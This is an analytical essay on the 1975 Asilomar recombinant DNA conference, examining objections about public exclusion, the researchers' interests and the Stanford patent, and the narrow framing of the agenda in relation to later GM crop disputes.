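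The participants received the statement, about 2,500 words long, at 8:30 on Thursday morning. Discussion began at nine and had to end by noon. Berg presented the text, and the participants went through it provision by provision. They proposed amendments so quickly that Dworkin found it difficult or impossible to write them down. Those who asked to hear a proposal again or discuss it further were told that time was short and that the wording did not have to be perfect because this was not a "legal" document. Joshua Lederberg complained that the organizers were "railroading" the group. According to Fredrickson, Cohen protested before the final vote that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording. The statement passed by an overwhelming majority shortly before noon, and the organizers redrafted it before submitting it to the government in the spring.

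Lederberg's complaint is weak evidence for the public's case, because he feared that the rules would be too strict and wanted more time for scientists alone. But the haste does undermine the claim that the rules came from three and a half days of expert deliberation, since the experts spent three days on plasmids and viruses and one morning on the rules. Dworkin wrote that the procedure was "nearly beyond belief" to someone steeped in American law.

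### An expert town meeting

Dworkin did not reject the procedure for being strange, because ordinary legal institutions also handle new science badly. The conference reminded Dworkin of the town meetings of seventeenth- and eighteenth-century New England, where townspeople settled their common affairs. Historians describe these towns as small places where neighbors watched one another closely and badly wanted to keep the peace. In practice, the selectmen, a few leading residents who ran the town's business, proposed a course of action and the meeting ratified it. Because they had all agreed in public, the townspeople then felt morally bound by the decision.

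The biologists at Asilomar slept in shared rooms, ate together at fixed hours and seldom left the grounds. They already agreed about most things. The agencies that funded the meeting expected a result, reporters were watching, and the participants wanted to get back to their research. So the organizers made proposals, and the other participants approved them. This helps explain why so many scientists obeyed restrictions they disliked.

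The agreement reached at Asilomar could mean little to people who had not attended, because they had promised nothing. A New England town meeting left out many residents, but those who voted at least had to live in the town afterward. Asilomar was a meeting of a profession about a danger that extended to everyone else. It had less formal power than a town meeting, since its statement was not law anywhere and only advised a government agency in the United States.

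Dworkin argued that the conference appeared to reach consensus only because the strongest opponents stayed away. The organizers had invited opponents, but Dworkin thought it made tactical sense for them to refuse. They were too few to count on blocking a statement or winning one against the research. If they had come and either joined in a compromise or voted no and lost, they would have made the statement look more legitimate and undercut their demand that the public take part. Staying away also left them free to criticize.

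This explanation overstates the boycott's effect on the size of the majority. Even if all eight signers of the open letter had come and voted no, the statement would still have passed easily. Their absence probably affected the discussion more than the vote. Dworkin reports that nobody at Asilomar raised the possibility of not doing recombinant DNA research at all.

The conference also suffered because some people stayed away. Fredrickson writes that Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, refused to sign the report of a working group that wanted most experiments with animal-virus DNA to resume under moderate precautions. Lewis wrote a one-person minority report asking that the experiments wait for safer vectors. A day later, the group issued an amended, unanimous report that recommended weakened organisms as well as secure laboratories. Lewis seems to have moved the group some distance, and others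 might have done the same on subjects the conference neglected. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, names Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, as someone whose presence would have improved the discussion.

### Reporters, invitations and the missing institution

Defenders of the organizers can point out that the meeting was hardly secret. By Dworkin's count, sixteen journalists attended, from outlets as different as *The New York Times* and *Rolling Stone*. But Fredrickson notes that the journalists had to agree to file nothing until the conference ended, so the public read about the decision only after the scientists had made it. This kind of publicity lets people object afterward, which is valuable, but gives them no part in the decision.

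The defenders have a better point about the seven months before Asilomar. The signers released the moratorium letter, which called for an international meeting, at a press conference, and it made newspaper headlines. Any member of Congress could have called a hearing in that time, but Kennedy held one only after the conference. The scientists did make policy without the public, but Kennedy's complaint that they made it in private is partly unfair, because elected officials had notice and did not act on it.

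Inviting opponents also counts for something, since organizers who wanted only applause would not have done it. But the opponents they invited were other scientists, who could argue at the meeting but had no right to attend. A broader guest list would not have solved this. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* reports that organizers gathered 300 people from six continents for the fiftieth anniversary in February 2025. Such a group can draw on far more kinds of experience than the one in 1975, but organizers still chose its members, so they cannot consent to a risk on behalf of anyone else.

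Dworkin defended the organizers by arguing that no good institution existed for public consent to a new and poorly understood technology. To blame six scientists for failing to invent one, Dworkin wrote, was to blame them for lacking a wisdom "that all humanity has lacked throughout its history." Science for the People had anticipated this defense. In its position paper, the group conceded that there was no mechanism for including the public, but called this "no excuse to proceed without public participation." It wanted scientists to wait while somebody created such a mechanism.

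Dworkin was right that the lack of a ready public body excuses the organizers from personal blame. Whether it also justified going ahead depends on how long they would have had to wait for one. NIH held a public hearing on its guidelines a year after Asilomar, and Cambridge set up a citizens' panel in the summer of 1976. Both were improvised, and neither required a new theory of democracy. The organizers had also not been looking for a public body. In 1974, David Baltimore described the coming conference as a way of "avoiding governmental responses," according to GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetic engineering. The excuse that no public body was ready is weaker when it comes from people who hoped to keep the government out.

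Science for the People brushed aside the harm that waiting would have done. The group wrote in 1976 that the benefits of the research would be worth the same whether they came in 20 years or 25, but the difference matters to a patient who needs the treatment in year 21. The group also set no deadline, and people who oppose a technology can always find public consultation inadequate. A pause of a year or so to hold hearings would have been much easier to justify than one that lasted until the critics were satisfied.

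### Stopping and starting again

The most appealing defense is that voluntarily refraining from dangerous research takes nothing from anyone, so scientists don't need the public's permission to do it. The biologists who signed the 1974 letter gave up experiments of their own, and people outside the laboratory became, if anything, a little safer.

This is nearly right as a defense of the moratorium. Watson and Cohen could object that the signers had put pressure on other scientists, and a patient could complain of delay, but neither objection is about an imposed risk. The defense fails for the conference, where the participants also voted on when to start again. On the last morning, Sydney Brenner put one sentence to them: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Fredrickson reports that they approved it overwhelmingly and with palpable relief. By their own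 account, the experiments might endanger other people, so voting to resume them meant imposing some risk, even with safeguards. A bus driver who suspects the brakes can pull over without consulting the passengers, but they have good reason to want a say if the driver then decides to carry on slowly.

A defender could reply that the biologists gave themselves no new powers. No law had forbidden the experiments before July 1974, and none did in February 1975. On this view, the moratorium was a favor to the public. When it ended, the scientists resumed work they had always been free to do, but with more precautions, so the public was better protected than in 1973.

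The reply shows that the conference left people safer than if the biologists had never spoken up, but not that anyone had agreed to the remaining risk. In 1973 scientists could do these experiments without asking because almost nobody had thought about the danger, and nobody at risk had approved that arrangement either. Once the scientists had warned publicly that the experiments might spread disease, they could no longer treat the work as a private matter between colleagues. The fact that something is legal also does very little to show that it is right to expose other people to it.

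The scientists might reply that the conference could only advise and that NIH made the real decision. NIH was a public agency, answerable to elected officials, and could act for citizens in a way that Berg and Brenner could not. But its advisory committee of scientists adopted the Asilomar terms the next day, which left no time for anyone outside the field to comment. Biologists had been working under the interim rules for a year by the time NIH held its public hearing. The added danger during that year was probably small, since few laboratories were equipped for the riskier experiments.

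## The objection that the rules served the researchers' interests

The biologists who wrote the rules wanted to return to experiments that could make their careers, and three months before Asilomar, Stanford University had applied for a patent on the basic technique. People who had no say in the rules might still have trusted them if the biologists had had nothing to gain.

Critics often treat three separate claims as one: that the biologists wrote the rules to protect themselves, that the rules favored them, and that people with a stake in research should not write its rules, whatever their motives. Each can be true without the others. Restaurant owners might write a town's hygiene code honestly and still produce one that suited them, and diners might reasonably want someone else to write it even if it was strict.

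### What the biologists were afraid of

The biologists openly wanted to keep the government out. David Baltimore had said so when describing the planned conference, and Roger Dworkin heard participants repeat it throughout the meeting. The lawyers encouraged them. Alexander Capron, interviewed by Michigan Public (2025), recalled the warning that if the researchers were not careful, people who knew less and had less sympathy for the field "would step in".

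The biologists were also afraid of being sued. Dworkin's warning about damages would have been obvious to lawyers, but the biologists' fear reminded him of a layperson's fear of germs escaping from a laboratory. He advised them to regulate themselves too much rather than too little if they wanted to avoid outside control. The next morning, several people who had drafted the conference statement said that the legal session had greatly influenced it.

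So self-protection made the rules stricter. A scientist who fears a lawsuit wants to be able to show that the laboratory took precautions, and one who fears Congress wants rules that will satisfy it. But this kind of caution may last only as long as the threat.

But researchers also had a reason to resist precautions, because they wanted to get back to work. At the earlier Asilomar meeting on tumor viruses, in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale complained that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay the control of cancer. Black said that even five or ten deaths might be "a small price" compared with the lives that the research would save. The historian Doogab Yi quotes the remark in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025). Black was worried about both grants and cancer patients, and probably could not have said how much each worry counted.

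Susan Wright, a historian of genetic engineering policy, calls Asilomar "an inherently political event" meant to support an earlier decision that NIH would develop voluntary controls. Her email is quoted in *spineless again*, a newsletter from the campaign group Biosafety Now. The dates fit this account, since NIH had set up its advisory committee several months before the conference. But Berg and the other signers had asked for both the committee and the conference in their published letter of July 1974, so this part of the plan was public.

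### The patent

The patent was much less public. In May 1974 *The New York Times* reported that bacteria could copy animal genes and might one day make insulin. Niels Reimers, who handled technology licensing at Stanford, read the article and approached the scientists. Berg had reservations about patenting academic work, and Stanley Cohen hesitated too, but Reimers persuaded Cohen that universities should not leave all the profits of their research to private industry. According to Yi, Cohen sent Stanford a formal description of the invention on June 24, naming Herbert Boyer as co-inventor. A month later, *Science* published the moratorium letter, which both men had signed. Stanford filed the patent application in November, while the moratorium was in force.

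John Morrow, the student from Berg's laboratory who had worked on the frog-gene experiment, refused to give up his claim to be an inventor. In January 1975 he wrote to Berg about the patent. He also asked Cohen and Boyer how they could patent work that NIH had mostly paid for. On February 10, two weeks before the conference, Reimers described discussions with Stanford biochemists about how other scientists would see the university's motives. Stanford was seeking a patent while some of its best-known scientists were telling everyone else to "go slow." People in Berg's office discussed abandoning the patent, but Stanford kept it.

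The geneticist and historian Matthew Cobb writes in the Los Angeles Review of Books that Berg was "horrified" to discover that the universities had secretly sought a patent. Cobb argues that self-regulation would have looked like "a way of getting rich quick" if the news had come out before or during the conference. Berg feared that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. It is unclear how many participants knew, since Yi writes that news of the application circulated at Asilomar but that most people in the field did not know about it. Robert Helling, a co-author of Cohen and Boyer's first experiment, asked Cohen about the patent at the meeting, and Cohen refused to discuss it.

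None of this shows that the organizers wrote the rules for money. Berg disliked the patent, and neither Cohen nor Boyer was on the organizing committee. Cohen told Stanford's patent attorney that he would not gain personally, and in June 1976 he told Reimers that he would not object if the university stopped pursuing the patent. Boyer had clearer commercial plans. He was considering making insulin and other hormones in bacteria as early as 1974, and he founded Genentech with the venture capitalist Robert Swanson in April 1976, two months before NIH issued its guidelines.

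Failing to disclose the patent application is harder to defend than filing it. Participants were deciding how far to trust one another's judgment about when to resume research, and a pending patent on the technique was relevant to that decision. Berg may have been right that the news would have distracted them, but people with a conflict of interest should not decide whether to disclose it, because they can nearly always say that disclosure would be a distraction.

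Hidden interests at the conference went beyond money. Researchers from Merck, General Electric and Searle attended openly, but Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation were involved in a secret biological weapons program their country had recently begun. Scientists who rely on colleagues to declare their interests have little protection against such concealment.

### How commercial ties spread

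Commercial ties multiplied after the conference. By 1977, Science for the People was reporting that molecular biologists were giving briefings on Wall Street. A Time cover story later reported that even Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, which James Watson headed, was planning a company.

Sheldon Krimsky tried to measure these ties in the May/June 1985 issue of Science for the People. He counted academics who sat on a biotechnology company's scientific advisory board, consulted for one over the long term, held a substantial share of one or helped to manage one. A preliminary search found 393. They included about a quarter of the members of the four sections closest to the field in the National Academy of Sciences, which the government often asks for advice on the effects of technology. Krimsky had examined only 28 percent of the companies on a list of 292, and thought the proportion of members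 with ties might exceed half in some sections.

These figures describe the field in about 1984, after a burst of new companies, and are very weak evidence of what anyone wanted in 1975. Krimsky was more worried about the supply of independent advice. After oil leaked from a well off Santa Barbara in 1969, California sued four oil companies, but experts at both state and private universities refused to testify. Petroleum engineers indicated they did not want to lose industry grants and consulting work. The government can work around one scientist's company tie by asking someone else, but if nearly everyone who understands the subject has such a tie, it can no longer get a disinterested opinion, even if no individual has behaved badly. So the case for leaving decisions to specialists was weaker in 1985 than it had been at Asilomar.

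### Whom the rules favored

The rules benefited biologists as a group by keeping oversight with NIH, which already funded them, and with a committee of mostly scientists. But the rules restricted some biologists more than others. Stanley Falkow, a microbiologist who worked on the plasmid panel, recalled that virologists' interests had heavily influenced the discussions, and complained that "the most stringent prohibitions" fell on people who worked with microorganisms. The conference barred some experiments with antibiotic resistance, and Cohen himself studied antibiotic-resistance plasmids.

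The race to make human insulin produced a clearer winner. Copying the natural human gene required P4 containment, which few laboratories had. Boyer did not want to work in a P4 laboratory, so in February 1977 he arranged for two chemists at a California hospital, Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, to build the gene artificially. An artificial gene contained only what its makers had put there, so Genentech could avoid the restrictions on natural DNA that slowed its academic rivals. In September 1978 its scientists produced human insulin in bacteria. Yi argues that the race might have ended differently without Asilomar.

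A signer of the moratorium letter thus gained a commercial advantage from the rules that followed. Nothing in Yi's account suggests that anyone wrote the rules for that purpose, and Riggs recalled that the controversy had changed the company's plan. Genentech also won by using a method with fewer unknowns, which a good safety rule should encourage.

One of its rivals behaved worse, and the episode is better evidence of a conflict of interest than anything in the wording of the rules. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher in Howard Goodman's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified, apparently because he had confused approval with certification. The scientists discovered the breach on February 4 but kept working with the bacteria long enough to show that one line contained the insulin gene. They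 eventually destroyed the material. A writer who spent about three months in Boyer's laboratory found that among the young scientists in the race, "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules." The guidelines left daily enforcement to the scientist in charge of each experiment, who had a strong reason to let the work continue in such a race.

Stanford said its patent would help enforce the guidelines, because companies would have to follow them to get a license. In *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977), the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) concluded that license conditions were no adequate substitute for legislation, but recommended letting universities keep such patents for the time being. The Justice Department thought the government should own inventions from research it had sponsored. Four members of NIH's advisory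 committee, the RAC, also favored government ownership, though their profession stood to gain from university ownership. Stanford eventually licensed the technique to 467 companies, according to GW Law's *Bertram Rowland and the Cohen/Boyer Cloning Patent*.

Britain offers a partial comparison, because laboratory workers' unions had seats on its advisory group. In *Molecular Politics*, a history of British and American policy from 1972 to 1982, Wright finds that the two countries' policies differed between 1976 and 1978, then converged as both governments loosened their controls under pressure from industry and fear of foreign competition. The union members seem to have made some difference for a while, but they did not stop the loosening. Scientists' control of the American rules therefore cannot fully explain why those rules were loosened.

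### Foxes guarding the chicken coop

Dworkin thought scientists should not govern science even if nobody could show that they had acted selfishly. When scientists set the controls on scientists, he wrote, others can accuse them of being foxes sent to guard the chicken coop. The scientists cannot disprove the accusation, because critics will call weak rules self-serving and can say that strict ones were meant to keep Congress away. Dworkin concluded that on such a controversial subject, the people in charge cannot carry "the weight of an unanswerable criticism, whether well founded or not."

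Some scientists saw the same problem. At NIH's public hearing on the draft guidelines, Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who worked with recombinant DNA, said that researchers might appear to have a vested interest in the recommendations. He suggested that NIH also consult civic groups and scientists from other disciplines.

As Dworkin states it, the argument would disqualify too many people. If an accusation is enough, anyone can remove an honest official by making one. Legislators can be accused of seeking votes, and the biologists' opponents of seeking attention. The argument also seems to be about whether people will accept a decision, not whether they have good reason to.

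The objection can be repaired, however. A judge whose brother is suing someone should let another judge hear the case, even if she would have been fair, because the other side cannot check. Outsiders were in a similar position in 1975. There were few measurements of the risk, so they had to rely on the biologists' judgment, and they could not tell whether the hope of a discovery had swayed it. Because they could not check, they lacked a good reason to accept the decision as rightfully made, which is a problem of legitimacy as well as public relations.

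NIH could not replace interested experts the way a court can usually replace a judge, because it could not find other experts who understood the technique and had no wish to use it. It could let the interested experts advise while others decided, and require the experts to declare their interests. Krimsky recommended disclosure, along with some preference for unaffiliated scientists in appointments and grants. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had suggested that experts with company ties might be more objective, because they understood both research and development. Krimsky replied that this confused objectivity with breadth of experience. Such a person may well know more, but still has a reason to avoid offending the company.

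### What the organizers gave up

Dworkin also gave the best defense of the organizers' motives. They had stopped their own work, invited their opponents and the press, and risked angering their colleagues. In 1978 he found it hard to believe that any of them was better off than if they had "left well enough alone." He thought it unfair to blame participants for considering their own ends as well as other people's.

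Berg's group was worse off for its restraint. Janet Mertz had made molecules that joined SV40 to a bacterial plasmid, and she might have been the first person to clone a gene if she had put them into bacteria. When someone at a meeting in August 1972 asked whether she had, she answered that she had sterilized them instead because of the hazard. Cohen and Boyer then used the joining method that she and a colleague had published, chose DNA that did not come from a tumor virus, and got the results that led to the patent. Mertz received no legal recognition as an inventor.

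The biologists were also the people most likely to get hurt. After the January 1973 meeting, Berg had his laboratory staff tested for antibodies to SV40. All of them had been exposed to the virus, though nobody reported an illness. This risk gives virologists a strong personal interest in laboratory safety. That interest is weaker for a laboratory head who no longer handles the cultures, and it does not necessarily extend to protecting the neighbors.

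Giving up some experiments for seven months could still serve the researchers' interests if it kept the government out for decades. But self-interest explains the conference better than the warning that came first. In 1973 there was no serious movement to regulate recombinant DNA, and biologists who cared only about their freedom would have done better to keep quiet. By the time of the conference in February 1975, their warnings had alarmed the public, and the risk of legislation was real. The same people could have raised the alarm mainly out of concern for safety and then written the rules partly to protect themselves.

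Even a selfish motive would not make the rules wrong. An engineer who hopes to win the contract for a bridge may still calculate the load correctly, and others can check the figures. In 1975, though, nobody had the measurements needed to check the containment levels. Later evidence could show whether a level had been too high or too low, so the biologists' response to that evidence tells us more about their motives than their statements at Asilomar do.

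### What would tell the two readings apart

If the biologists mainly wanted to avoid outside control, we would expect them to have kept the rules strict while Congress was considering a law and loosened them once that threat faded, whatever the experiments showed. If they were acting in good faith on an unknown risk, we would expect them to have loosened the rules when reassuring evidence came in, starting with the experiments it covered, and to have been willing to tighten them after a bad result, even without scrutiny from legislators.

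The timing of the changes may not settle the matter, because reassuring evidence would also make legislators lose interest. NIH relaxed its rules substantially from late 1978, when the bills in Congress were failing and new findings about genes had also eased some of the fears. Which studies existed before each change, and whether experts with no wish to use the technique agreed with the change, matter more. Gerry Waneck, a molecular biologist writing in the same 1985 issue of Science for the People as Krimsky, complained that NIH had relaxed the guidelines after "only a few risk assessment studies." Having so few studies would count against the biologists if the studies had missed the most worrying experiments, but a few well-chosen tests of the worst cases could justify relaxing the rules considerably.

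Competition from laboratories abroad complicates both predictions, because it could have loosened the American rules even while Congress was still threatening to act and there was no new evidence.

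## The objection that scientists decided which questions counted

Many scholars in science studies, the academic field that examines science as a social and political activity, think the biologists at Asilomar did more harm by restricting the agenda than by excluding the public. Even if the organizers had had nothing to gain from the research and had given half the seats to ordinary citizens, the same agenda would have kept those citizens discussing which bacteria to use in which kind of laboratory for three and a half days. They would not have discussed who should own the new organisms or whether anyone should plant them in fields.

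They call this framing, which means deciding before a debate starts which questions, risks and options it will cover. If a town council asks residents whether a new road should have two lanes or four, everyone can vote and still have no say in whether to build the road.

### How the subject shrank

People had been asking wider questions about biology for over a decade. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (Brandt, 2025), a history of the debate in the United States and West Germany, describes a 1962 London symposium where prominent scientists discussed controlling human reproduction. One of them, the geneticist Hermann Muller, had already proposed cloning outstanding people. In 1971 James Watson told a congressional panel that human cloning was "far too important to be left solely in the hands" of scientists and doctors.

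Paul Berg faced such questions early. That summer he described his planned SV40 experiment at a school for young biologists in Sicily, and about eighty people argued until midnight over whether anyone should do such work. Cobb, quoting a 1978 book on the controversy, writes that Berg would rather have talked about health hazards. But Berg also considered the ethics. Yi notes that Berg corresponded with the bioethicist Leon Kass, and that the January 1973 meeting on tumor viruses touched on the social side of genetic engineering.

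By February 1975 the subject had narrowed to laboratory accidents. Shortly before the conference, Kenneth Quade of Pembine, Wisconsin, wrote to ask Berg whether laboratories might soon produce human life by cloning or in artificial wombs. Berg replied by hand that "these matters are not the subject of the conference." The answer was reasonable, since splicing genes into bacteria had little to do with cloning people. But Quade had also pointed out that well-known scientists had urged the public to start discussing the ethics of genetic engineering, and the public had no place to do so at the conference.

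In his opening remarks, Baltimore ruled weapons off the agenda even though he called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare." The organizers also left the plasmid group's call for a weapons treaty out of the final statement. When someone asked why, Baltimore said the omission was deliberate, because some participants saw the matter as "a philosophical question of rights of free inquiry."

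Cobb, citing Susan Wright's study of the conference tapes, reports that participants also tried repeatedly to add that nobody should do certain experiments under any circumstances. Berg and Baltimore resisted. Berg then proposed saying that some experiments should not be done with the containment available at the time, and this compromise passed with few dissenters. It changed the question from whether an experiment should be done at all to whether laboratories could contain it. The episode is some of the best evidence for the critics, because the participants had raised the wider question themselves and the organizers reworded it.

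*Asilomar déjà vu?* (Stevens and Newman, 2025) quotes the historian Charles Weiner, who wrote that the conference had concentrated "on the means, not the ends." The organizers could defend this focus as modesty, since biologists had no special right to decide the ethics of altering people.

The critics answer that scientists still decided the goals of the research when they kept them off the agenda. Once the research resumed, anyone who doubted that it should happen at all had lost without being heard. This is true of the experiments, but less true of their later uses, because a vote to put animal genes into bacteria under safe conditions did not commit any government to approving a crop or allowing changes to a human embryo.

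### The argument of "CRISPR Democracy"

Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut (2015) made the fullest case against the narrow agenda in *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*. CRISPR is a cheap and precise way to alter DNA, and by 2015 it had made inheritable changes to humans look feasible. Baltimore and Berg had joined a call for a moratorium on such changes, and the US National Academies were planning an international summit. Jasanoff and her colleagues feared that the planners would model the summit on a flattering memory of Asilomar.

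They call this memory "Asilomar-in-memory" and find it in Berg's 2008 essay, which credits the conference with letting geneticists "push research to its limits without endangering public health." They reject that sentence's assumptions that geneticists are entitled to take research as far as it will go and that only the kind of danger experts can measure is a reason to stop them. One sentence from a retrospective would be weak evidence of what a profession believes, but others have adopted it. ICGEB's *The Future of Biotech Governance*, a news release from an international biotechnology research center, repeated Berg's phrase almost word for word in 2025.

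Jasanoff and colleagues argue that because the biologists knew about bacteria, they defined the danger as the escape of bacteria and the remedy as containment. Once everyone accepts that escape is the issue, specialists in bacteria become the natural judges, and anyone who objects on other grounds seems not to have understood the science. Jasanoff and colleagues cite studies of technical controversies in which opponents understood the facts but had different ideas about how to live with the technology. For example, a farmer could accept every finding about a seed's safety and still not want to depend on one company for it.

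A narrow idea of risk also leaves out who benefits. Critics point out that some Americans still could not afford insulin thirty-five years after Genentech made it in bacteria. The example shows that safety was not all that mattered to patients, but drug prices depend on patent law and health policy, which a conference of biologists could not change.

Jasanoff and her colleagues also dispute the view, held by many scientists, that the absence of a national law on recombinant DNA is a sign that Asilomar satisfied the public. They list later efforts to repair trust. NIH added a few public members to its advisory committee, the RAC. When Watson became the first head of the Human Genome Project, he set aside money to study its ethical and social effects, partly so that nobody could accuse him of being "a closet eugenicist." Later the National Academies recommended special oversight committees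 for research on human embryonic stem cells. These measures suggest that one meeting did not settle the matter. A defender could still say that scientists noticed new worries and responded to them, as they should in a decent system of self-regulation.

Finally, the essay argues that judgments about a new technology have to be provisional, because people find out what they care about by living with it. Internet users, for instance, had used search engines for about twenty years before European law gave them a right to have some outdated results removed. The essay recommends a method that the US National Research Council proposed in 1996, in which experts and the public alternate between gathering facts and discussing values, and revisit the original questions as they learn more. Participants must also be free to reject the technology.

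This is the most useful part of the essay, but it weakens the complaint about 1975. If nobody can know at the start which questions will matter, it is hard to blame the organizers for failing to foresee a dispute over seeds. A fairer criticism is that they didn't arrange for anyone to return to the agenda later. The NIH guidelines provided for revising only the safety levels.

### From a narrow agenda to distrust

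Benjamin Hurlbut has continued the argument on his own. Hurlbut (2015), in *Limits of Responsibility*, describes how biologists and ethicists who called themselves "interested stakeholders" held a retreat in Napa, California, to start the discussion of inheritable gene editing. Starting the discussion gave them a large influence on where it began. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, writes that scientific self-regulation may win the public's acquiescence and protect scientists' freedom in the short run, but that in the end it has produced "reactive distrust."

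Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies science policy at the University of Michigan, makes a similar claim. She criticized the conference in the title of her article *Governance Lessons for CRISPR/Cas9 from the Missed Opportunities of Asilomar* (2015). In a 2025 editorial, summarized in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), she argued that the conference reinforced the idea that only scientific experts should guide regulation and that physical risks should come first. In a talk the next month, reported in the school's *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar's legacy* (2025), she linked this idea to "a growing crisis of public trust."

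These critics argue that the public had a right to help choose the questions. This is a moral claim about legitimacy, and it could be correct even if everyone had been content with the biologists' agenda. The critics also make the factual claim that a narrow agenda loses the public's trust, and their main evidence is the long dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops.

### The questions that came back with GM crops

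The first GM food crop, a tomato, went on sale in the United States in 1994. By 2024 farmers were growing biotech crops on 206 million hectares, and about 32 countries had approved growing them, according to *Rethinking progress*, a 2025 review. *Cultivating awareness* (2025) reports that Spain and Portugal are the only European Union countries that grow such crops.

Scientists broadly agree that the GM foods now on sale are no riskier to eat than other food (*Genetically Modified and Gene-Edited Organisms*, a 2026 review). Some of the opposition was nonetheless about health, but much of it concerned matters that the biologists had not discussed in 1975. The table combines examples from Jasanoff and colleagues, from Parthasarathy's editorial and from *Beyond the lab*, a 2025 review of crop research.

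| Question missing in 1975 | How it came back |
|---|---|
| Should anyone release engineered organisms outdoors? | American activists sued to make the authorities obey environmental law, including the duty to prepare impact statements |
| Who should own the genes and the seeds? | Some governments in the global South contested patents on GM crops, and a worldwide movement opposed the seed company Monsanto |
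| What will happen to farmers and local varieties? | Critics in India and Tanzania defended farmers' control of seed; Mexico and Ecuador rejected gene-edited crops to protect biodiversity and local heritage |
| Do consumers want the products? | Consumers organized boycotts, and some countries restricted imports of American crops, which led to a case at the World Trade Organization |
| Should a country use the technology at all? | Several governments adopted moratoria or bans |

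Protesters also destroyed research plots. Jasanoff and her colleagues call the conflict "at times tragic" and describe it as citizens around the world reopening questions that Asilomar had closed.

Not every item on the list is clearly a loss. Almost everyone loses from a wrecked experiment, or from a lawsuit that proper consultation would have made unnecessary, but a ban may be what the people of a country want. Critics who believe the public should be free to refuse a technology cannot count every refusal as damage done by Asilomar, since in some cases the public is exercising that freedom.

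The critics' point about the global South is stronger. According to Jasanoff and colleagues, no one from a developing country attended the 1975 meeting. Molecular biologists in California were least likely to think of the subjects that later caused trouble in those countries, such as patents and the independence of small farmers. The complaint persists. *They ignore social issues*, a 2025 study of Indonesian opinions on plant gene technologies, notes in its introduction that researchers have rarely asked people in the global South what they think of gene editing.

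### Would a broader agenda have prevented the conflict?

The match between the missing questions and the later disputes makes the causal story plausible, but several facts count against it.

One problem with this objection is that the same research agenda led to products that the public received very differently. Medicines made with recombinant DNA came out of the research that Asilomar allowed to resume, and *Genetically Modified and Gene-Edited Organisms* finds that the public generally accepts such products while mostly rejecting GM food. Patients get an obvious benefit from a new drug, while shoppers got little from a crop that made weeding easier for the farmer. So the critics are probably right that the distribution of benefits mattered, but it mattered because of what companies chose to sell in the 1990s.

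The claim that a narrow agenda breeds distrust also fits poorly with the geography. *Cultivating awareness* reports more acceptance of GM crops in the United States than in Europe. If the claim were right, we would expect the most distrust in the United States, where the biologists met and where NIH turned their terms into rules. Hurlbut might answer that Americans have merely acquiesced so far. But if he counts acceptance as acquiescence and opposition as distrust, no result could show that he is wrong.

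West Germany comes closer to a test, because its dispute over genetic engineering began earlier. Brandt shows that German philosophers, theologians and biologists attacked the ideas of the 1962 London symposium throughout the later 1960s, often comparing them with Nazi eugenics. After the first test-tube baby was born in Britain in 1978, many Germans saw the genetic alteration of people as a real prospect. The antinuclear, environmental and feminist movements took up the subject in the early 1980s. None of this depended on what 140 scientists had discussed in California. But Brandt writes mainly about fears of altering human beings, so her history explains general German unease about genetic engineering better than it explains opposition to a particular crop.

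Germany also tried a broad agenda. In 1984 its parliament set up a commission of outside experts and members of every parliamentary party, which spent more than two years studying the social and economic opportunities and risks of gene technology. This was much closer to what the critics recommend than anything at Asilomar, and the commission reported years before GM crops reached the market. Germany does not grow them today. The discussion may have made the eventual refusal more legitimate, but it did not bring agreement.

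Other causes contributed in the 1990s. *Genetically modified foods and human health*, a 2026 review, attributes public concern partly to increased pesticide use, uncertain regulation and media reporting. In *The Asilomar Process*, Davatelis lists the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the drug thalidomide and mad cow disease among the events that lost science its public support. Europeans unsurprisingly doubted official assurances about food after mad cow disease.

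Governments also made many decisions in the nineteen years between Asilomar and the first GM tomato. The NIH guidelines of 1976 addressed outdoor release by prohibiting it. The United States later allowed it, and the Reagan administration decided to regulate the products of genetic engineering under existing laws, without treating the process as a special concern. Jasanoff and her colleagues trace that decision to the way the biologists had defined risk in 1975. That influence is likely, but the administration disliked regulation and so had its own reasons to prefer existing laws.

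A broader agenda in 1975 would therefore probably not have prevented the conflict. Nobody at Asilomar could have predicted which companies would own the seeds, or that the first big products would mainly help farmers control weeds and insects. A broad public discussion in the 1980s, before American officials approved the first releases, would have had a much better chance of reducing it, because by then people could see what the companies were planning and could still change the rules.

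### What a four-day meeting could have done

The organizers' best reply is that a meeting with a broader agenda would not have settled anything. The fiftieth-anniversary conference gives them some support. According to Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), its wide agenda produced 27 separate appeals, none of them binding and each needing the support of only 10 percent of participants. In 1975 the biologists produced one document that NIH could turn into rules.

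But the organizers could have kept the meeting on safety and still added a paragraph naming the questions they had not considered and the bodies that ought to consider them. The 1974 moratorium letter had done something similar by asking NIH to set up a committee. The plasmid group had even written the paragraph on weapons. Baltimore attributed its omission to the disagreement over free inquiry, so lack of time does not explain it.

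Defenders add that other institutions could take up the questions the scientists left out, and one had already taken up weapons. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that the Biological Weapons Convention, an international treaty, came into force on March 26, 1975, a month after the conference. Cobb writes that Baltimore learned that the treaty covered the development of new weapons only afterward, when an American arms control official telephoned him. In 1980 the member countries agreed that this included weapons made with recombinant DNA. However, the Soviet Union signed the treaty and broke it, so a sentence about weapons in the biologists' statement would probably not have stopped its program.

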